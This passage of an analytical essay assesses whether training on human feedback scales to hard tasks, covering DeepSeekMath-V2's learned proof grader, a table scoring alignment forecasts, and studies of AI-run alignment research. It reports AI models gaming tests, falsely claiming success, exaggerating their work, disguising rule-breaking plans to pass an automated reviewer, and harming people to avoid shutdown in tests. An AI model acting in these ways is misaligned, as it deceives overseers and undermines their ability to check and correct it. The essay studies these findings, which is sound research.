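Proof-writing helps to separate the explanations. A proof in ordinary language has no final number for a program to check, and training on final answers does not teach models to write sound proofs. Shao and colleagues found that models trained that way often claimed flawed proofs were valid. The researchers could keep the strong base model, large amounts of compute and long written reasoning that had helped R1, but they had to return to a learned reward.

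They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model then learned to act as the grader. It read a proof, listed any faults and gave a score, and its reward was

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

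so a grader that gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0 earned half the reward.

A grader could earn this reward by scoring a bad proof correctly, even if it invented the faults it cited. The mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's written comments, and a second model learned from those scores to check whether the reported faults were real. When this check became part of the grader's reward, the average quality of its comments, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scoring of proofs remained just as accurate. The second model's measurement is weaker evidence of improvement than a fresh judgement by mathematicians would be.

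The model that wrote the proofs, the prover, then trained against the grader. It had to assess its own proof as well, and its reward was

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A fatally flawed proof earned a reward of 0.24 if the prover accurately explained what was wrong with it, and nothing if the prover claimed it was complete. The grader's verdict was the standard in both cases, so a proof with a flaw that the grader missed could still earn the full reward.

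As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues gave the mathematicians several of the grader's analyses of each proof to check, and noticed that confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one, as Christiano had argued about security holes in code. They eventually automated the checking too. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and other runs of the model voted on whether the reported faults were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score survived the vote, the proof received that score. If no analysis turned up a real fault, it received 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the mathematicians' labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgement.

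DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the grader that trained the model. The model needed a great deal of computing at test time: it began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds.

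This comes close to the recursive reward modelling that Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. Proof-writing requires expertise, unlike summarising books, so Shao and colleagues gave much better evidence than the books project that human judgements can improve a model's skill at a hard task.

Still, it only partly supports the older idea. The judges were mathematicians, who could have assessed many of the proofs alone, whereas sandwiching was supposed to let non-experts match experts. They scored proofs against a written marking scheme instead of comparing pairs of answers. The model also began with training on reasoning in mathematics and code, much of which probably came from earlier work with verifiable rewards. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the experts' scores, so it is unknown how much those scores contributed to the final result.

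A system could also reach this level without relying on human judgement. Shao and colleagues note that another system, Seed-Prover, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025 by writing its proofs in a formal language that a program can check.

The result weakens the claim that learned rewards inevitably fail under heavy optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while the language model trained against it. Shao and colleagues repeatedly retrained their grader on the prover's newest proofs, had it reason before scoring, and checked its reasons. With a strong base model and enough compute, a learned reward that improved alongside the model produced large gains. Fixed reward models may therefore have failed more because of how developers used human judgement than because of limits on what models can learn from it.

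Proofs are unusually well suited to this approach because everything needed to find a mistake is on the page or follows from accepted mathematics. A grader could also be trained on doctors' scores of answers about warfarin, but a fault in the advice may depend on the patient's history or on clinical evidence that the answer leaves out. Running the grader 64 times would help detect a contradiction in the text, but would not reveal how often similar patients bleed.

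## Scoring the expectations one by one

Each statement gets one of five verdicts at each of two dates, 12 September 2024 and the end of November 2026. The newest evidence for the second verdict is from September 2026.

- Met by the route named: the expected result has happened, and published evidence ties it to the method the writer had in mind.
- Met by another route: the result has happened, but through a different method, or one that developers have not described well enough to identify.
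- Not met: the result has not happened yet. If the statement has no date, or a date still to come, this is not a failed prediction.
- Never properly tested: nobody has published the experiment that would decide it.
- Too vague to score: reasonable readers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

The same rule applies to doubters, for whom the route is the reason they gave for expecting trouble. A method does not count as having failed just because nobody tried it.

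### Why there is no probability score

A common way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.81 and 0.36. When OpenAI wrote in 2022 that something was "likely", it could have meant either number, so its score would depend largely on which probability the grader assigned to the word.

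Almost nobody gave a probability that reinforcement learning from human feedback would extend to hard tasks. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* put the chance of transformative AI by 2032 at more than 5%, but that is only a lower bound and covers AI developed by any method. Yudkowsky's remark that 19 in 20 bright ideas disappoint was about machine learning in general. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that his approach was "pretty likely going to work".

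Leike wrote or co-wrote at least five of the thirteen statements in the table, so a count of the verdicts is not a comparison of thirteen independent forecasters.

### The verdicts

The last four rows are doubts, including one held by the optimists at OpenAI.

| Statement | September 2024 | November 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: comparisons beat imitation where demonstrations take great skill | Never properly tested | Never properly tested | The closest comparison used summaries of book passages, which take no special skill |
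| OpenAI, 2020: AI tools could let people judge increasingly complicated work | Met by the route named | Met by the route named | Critiques, chatbots and debates made judges more accurate, though they still missed many errors |
| Cotra, 2021: the summarisation method could work on significantly harder tasks | Never properly tested | Never properly tested | Book summaries took longer to judge but needed no expertise |
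| Wu and colleagues, 2021: the techniques could apply to any task | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Developers can apply a technique to a task without getting good results |
| Cotra, 2022: HFDT scales far | Not met | Not met | AI does well-defined research work, but people still choose the problems |
| OpenAI, 2022: existing ideas suffice for AI that substantially advances alignment research | Not met | Met by another route | Models do much of the engineering, but nobody has shown that human judgements taught them to |
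| OpenAI, 2022: judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it | Never properly tested | Never properly tested | No published test has people judge alignment research that is beyond them |
| Leike, 2022: AI does "pretty hard tasks" while people can still evaluate everything | Too vague to score | Never properly tested | The tasks are now hard by most standards, but nobody has shown that people catch the errors |
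| OpenAI, 2023: the core problems of superintelligence alignment solved in four years | Not met | Not met | The deadline is July 2027 |
| OpenAI, 2022: preference training falls short once people cannot judge the work | Met by the route named | Met by the route named | Unaided raters had marked hundreds of flawed answers in ChatGPT's training data as flawless |
| Cotra, 2022: judges' mistakes teach models to deceive them | Never properly tested | Met by another route | Models misreport their work, but automatic tests may have taught them this as much as people did |
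| Christiano, 2023: imitation works nearly as well as preference training | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Raters preferred models trained on comparisons, but "nearly" allows for a gap |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023: no form of preference training fully overcomes people's inability to judge hard tasks | Never properly tested | Never properly tested | Nobody has published an attempt that trains on assisted lay judgements of expert work |

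At the cut-off date, two statements had come true by the method they named, three had not been met, five had not been properly tested and three were too vague to score. By November 2026, two more had come true by a different method, and "never properly tested" was still the most common verdict. It applies to both optimistic and doubtful statements, because the same experiment is needed to test both and has not been run.

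The two expectations that came true in the way predicted were that people judge badly without AI help and that they judge better with it. Both could hold even if training on those judgements did not make a model more skilled.

The verdict on deception changed because of how models behaved after the cut-off. The main experiment on whether training teaches models to mislead their judges is in dispute, but models trained with much more reinforcement learning showed clearer signs of misbehaviour. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic in 2024, recalled in *Alignment is not solved*, his January 2026 retrospective, that o1 had shown high rates of deception in tests and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on the tests used to check its code. Cotra had expected models to exploit people's errors of judgement, but cheating on a test exploits a flaw in an automatic check, so her prediction about behaviour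 was more accurate than her explanation.

### The part people play in Cotra's assumption

Cotra's "HFDT scales far" assumption is hard to score because her definition of human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) also allows automatic rewards. She chose the name because she expected human feedback "to play an essential role". She compared the model to an employee whose boss has the final say but relies heavily on sales figures.

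On that comparison, a developer who rewards a program for passing its tests is still using human judgement, since someone chose the tests and decided to trust them. Almost any training method would then count as HFDT, and the assumption could hardly be wrong about the method. If "essential" means that people judge the work themselves, DeepSeek's R1-Zero counts against the assumption. Cotra was right that reinforcement learning on difficult problems could produce large gains, but here a program checked the answers, so nobody had to judge the solutions.

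The outcome she assumed is also demanding, because her hypothetical model can advance research without supervision in fields such as chip design, biotechnology, materials science and machine learning. A model that proves new theorems would do this in only one field, where a program can often check the result. The verdict therefore stays at "not met". A reader who thinks well-defined research tasks lasting a few days are enough could change it to "met by another route".

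It also matters whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Cotra expected training on a wide range of difficult tasks to give the model a general understanding that it could use on new problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that training on mostly checkable tasks will produce good judgement in research. They accept that models have become good at writing, which no program can score. But people can judge writing fairly reliably, so the researchers attribute the progress to human feedback and models' critiques of their own work on similar tasks. If they are right, preference training helped with fuzzy tasks that are easy to judge, and hard research questions remain a separate problem.

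### Alignment research with a score

The assessment of OpenAI's 2022 forecast about alignment research changed the most. In September 2024, no published work came close to fulfilling it. Two years later, AI systems were carrying out whole research cycles on one type of problem.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included flattery, deception and complying with harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate system then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated for each one

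share of gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 0.3, while one that closed half of each gap would score 0.5. Claude therefore had to improve the behaviour on several tests, not just one. It lost the entire score if the small model became significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

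The highest-scoring methods improved results for all ten faults on another benchmark that Claude had never been told about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours, on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed one.

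That comparison is biased in Claude's favour. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI systems search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

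Claude also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually it resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In a few cases it disguised a rule-breaking plan so that the reviewing system would approve it. None of the methods reported as successful came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that Claude was not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to fix all ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered the same ten faults, so the scores don't show that Sonnet's version was nearly as well aligned in general as the released one.

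Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked, without relying on people's opinions of the research. Some of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so their results are less certain than checking the answer to 17 × 24. But the success still came from scoring research in a way that a machine could calculate, whereas the 2022 plan was for people to judge research that had no such score.

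### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Claude model on research of the second kind. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Claude had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments to answer each question and write a paper. Those researchers then reviewed Claude's work as they would a conference submission.

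They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Claude did all the engineering without human help, and its first ideas were close to the original authors'. But it tested them on small datasets it had put together by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as important findings. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

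Claude also had AI reviewers criticise its drafts. They never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Claude mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. This weakens the premise about skill more than the premise about judging, because the criticisms were often sound, but receiving them during the project was not enough for Claude to produce good research. The experiment did not test whether training on such criticisms would help.

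Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. They planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so these rejections apply to systems that developers had already begun to replace.

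The two studies used different software around the model and set different standards, since improving a benchmark is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. Even so, the contrast is striking, because the same model did very well when it had a score to improve and very badly when it had to decide what would count as progress. *Can we safely automate alignment research* had made a similar distinction in 2025, arguing that conceptual research would be harder to automate than experiments because people can often evaluate it only by thinking about it. It also argued that automated experiments could help researchers develop better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

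### What OpenAI and Anthropic report from inside

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work.

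The same figures also show that the systems still depended on people. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning accounted for very little of the systems' output, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may have excluded many of the tasks whose results were hardest to judge.

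Leike's account of Anthropic is similar. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll is a rough measure of how much the tools help, and the respondents work for the company that makes them.

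None of these publications explains how much of the models' research ability came from human judgements. Chen and colleagues write that the early version of Opus 4.8 had received some supervised training with alignment data but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become "a much bigger deal" since 2022, but he did not give the proportions of human, synthetic and automatic rewards. OpenAI described how it paused and restricted reinforcement learning on its newest models in the summer of 2026, but not what the models were rewarded for.

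The verdict of "met by another route" therefore depends on counting faster experiments and better engineering as a substantial advance in alignment research, and on giving no credit for a route that developers have not disclosed. A stricter reader would keep the verdict at "not met" until an AI system produced an important new idea. Under either standard, part of OpenAI's forecast looks sound. OpenAI had said that useful systems would not require fundamentally new alignment ideas, and Leike reported that simple interventions had been very effective at correcting the models of 2025.

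### The promised coding tasks

In August 2022 OpenAI said it was assembling a set of programming problems whose solutions people would struggle to judge without help, and that it hoped to release the set soon. It continued to work on helping people judge code, and its 2024 CriticGPT project used a model to help contractors find bugs. It is unclear whether OpenAI finished or released the earlier set, so the table has no row for this plan.

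A public version would have been a useful test of the claims by Cotra, Leike, and Casper and colleagues in a field that requires expertise. Outside researchers could have trained one programming model on unaided judgements and another on assisted judgements of the same tasks, then used careful expert review to compare the models.

OpenAI also said it planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that could help with their work. Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom worked at universities and other outside organisations, used GPT-5.6 Sol for one of their research trials, so outside researchers did eventually get such models.

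### Superalignment without its team

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike said on leaving that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. By that September he was helping to lead alignment work at Anthropic, and he told TIME that the field had made "a lot of good progress" in the previous year, particularly on helping people give better feedback on complex tasks.

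The goal of solving the core problems by July 2027 remains open, but the remaining steps look too large for the time left. In a July 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he wanted AI systems to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because people would otherwise limit how much faster the work could go. If people still have to do 1% of the work, the same number of people can produce at most 100 times as much, and if they have to do 10%, at most ten times as much.

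OpenAI's intervention figures suggest that its systems were far from 99% in the summer of 2026. Its target for an automated AI researcher is now March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline. The original plan was to build such a researcher first and have it solve the harder problem, so OpenAI now expects to have the researcher only after the date by which it had hoped to solve that problem. The company also wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

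*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay published a few months before OpenAI announced the team, expected this kind of plan to "work in many worlds but very much not all". A single outcome can't show whether that was right. The essay also guessed that the plan would end in ambiguity, with people unsure whether they had solved the problem, which describes 2026 fairly well. Leike's retrospective called alignment increasingly solvable, while *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for its author's colleagues at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but still considered the main problem unsolved.

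### What the forecasters have said since

Leike, one of the original optimists, acknowledges in his retrospective that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable labels do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model or a judge to reason add little.

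If that guess is right, the disappointing results may reflect the available tests more than any weakness in assisted judging, because a task on which longer thought makes no difference is a poor stand-in for research. The team would also have lacked a good way to find out whether its methods worked. Leike no longer thinks that automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. He argues that researchers can measure progress in several areas, including control of untrustworthy AI and learning from weak teachers, and can write detailed marking schemes for others. His 2022 case relied instead on people being able to judge research with AI help.

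In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike praised human feedback on each step of a mathematical solution but said it was "very unclear" whether it would compete in the long run with reinforcement learning on final answers. DeepSeek-R1 later showed how much reinforcement learning on final answers alone could improve a model's mathematics. Leike also said that an automated alignment researcher need not be the most capable system possible, because it would not have to compete in the market. A developer could therefore accept some loss of ability in exchange for work that people could follow. The success of verifiable rewards in commercial models does not refute that argument, though no developer appears to have built an automated researcher that way.

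*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work for the hardest judgements in alignment research, because these require people to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, wrote the paper with Bowkis and others. If ten independent studies each halve the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may provide no reassurance. A judge who checks each study separately could approve every one and still reach the wrong conclusion.

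Bowkis and colleagues still consider improved oversight one of the two leading approaches. The other is training on easier tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. They propose tests in which non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can mark, similar to the sandwiching experiments Cotra proposed in 2021.

In a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after publication, Christiano wrote that preference training was great but that he still thought people exaggerated how much it changes models' behaviour compared with the alternatives. He also admitted that his early schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He had hoped to apply preference training to language models by mid-2018 and to have a first version of a more elaborate method that year.

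### Skill and intent

The scores change if "extend to hard tasks" must have the same meaning for every expectation. The next table gives verdicts on the five broadest optimistic statements under each meaning, as of November 2026.

| Statement | Models become skilled at hard tasks | Models do what people intend on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2021: harder tasks | Never properly tested | Never properly tested |
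| Cotra, 2022: HFDT scales far | Not met | No claim; she expected the opposite |
| OpenAI, 2022: AI that advances alignment research | Met by another route | Not met |
| Leike, 2022: "pretty hard tasks" with everything evaluated | Met by another route | Never properly tested |
| OpenAI, 2023: superintelligence alignment | Not met; no human-level automated researcher yet | Not met |

Two of the five expectations have come true on the skill reading, though by a different method, and none has on the intent reading. Leike's statement scores differently on the two readings because it has two parts. Models can now do tasks that most people would call pretty hard, but nobody has shown that people can evaluate everything the models do.

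Developers have made real progress on intent. Anthropic measures it mainly with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Leike reported that, by this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 (May 2025). Anthropic had also tested whether models would harm people to avoid being shut down, and targeted training almost eliminated this behaviour. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the improvement is too small for what is now at stake.

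The evidence is less favorable for long and difficult work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, argues that models exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on harder or larger tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

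These findings are consistent with the audits. A model can refuse to blackmail anyone and still exaggerate how well it has done a job, and such exaggeration is more relevant to the forecasts of 2020–2023. The percentages come from tasks the testers knew were impossible, so they knew any claim of success was false, but a reviewer would not know the answer to an open research question in advance.
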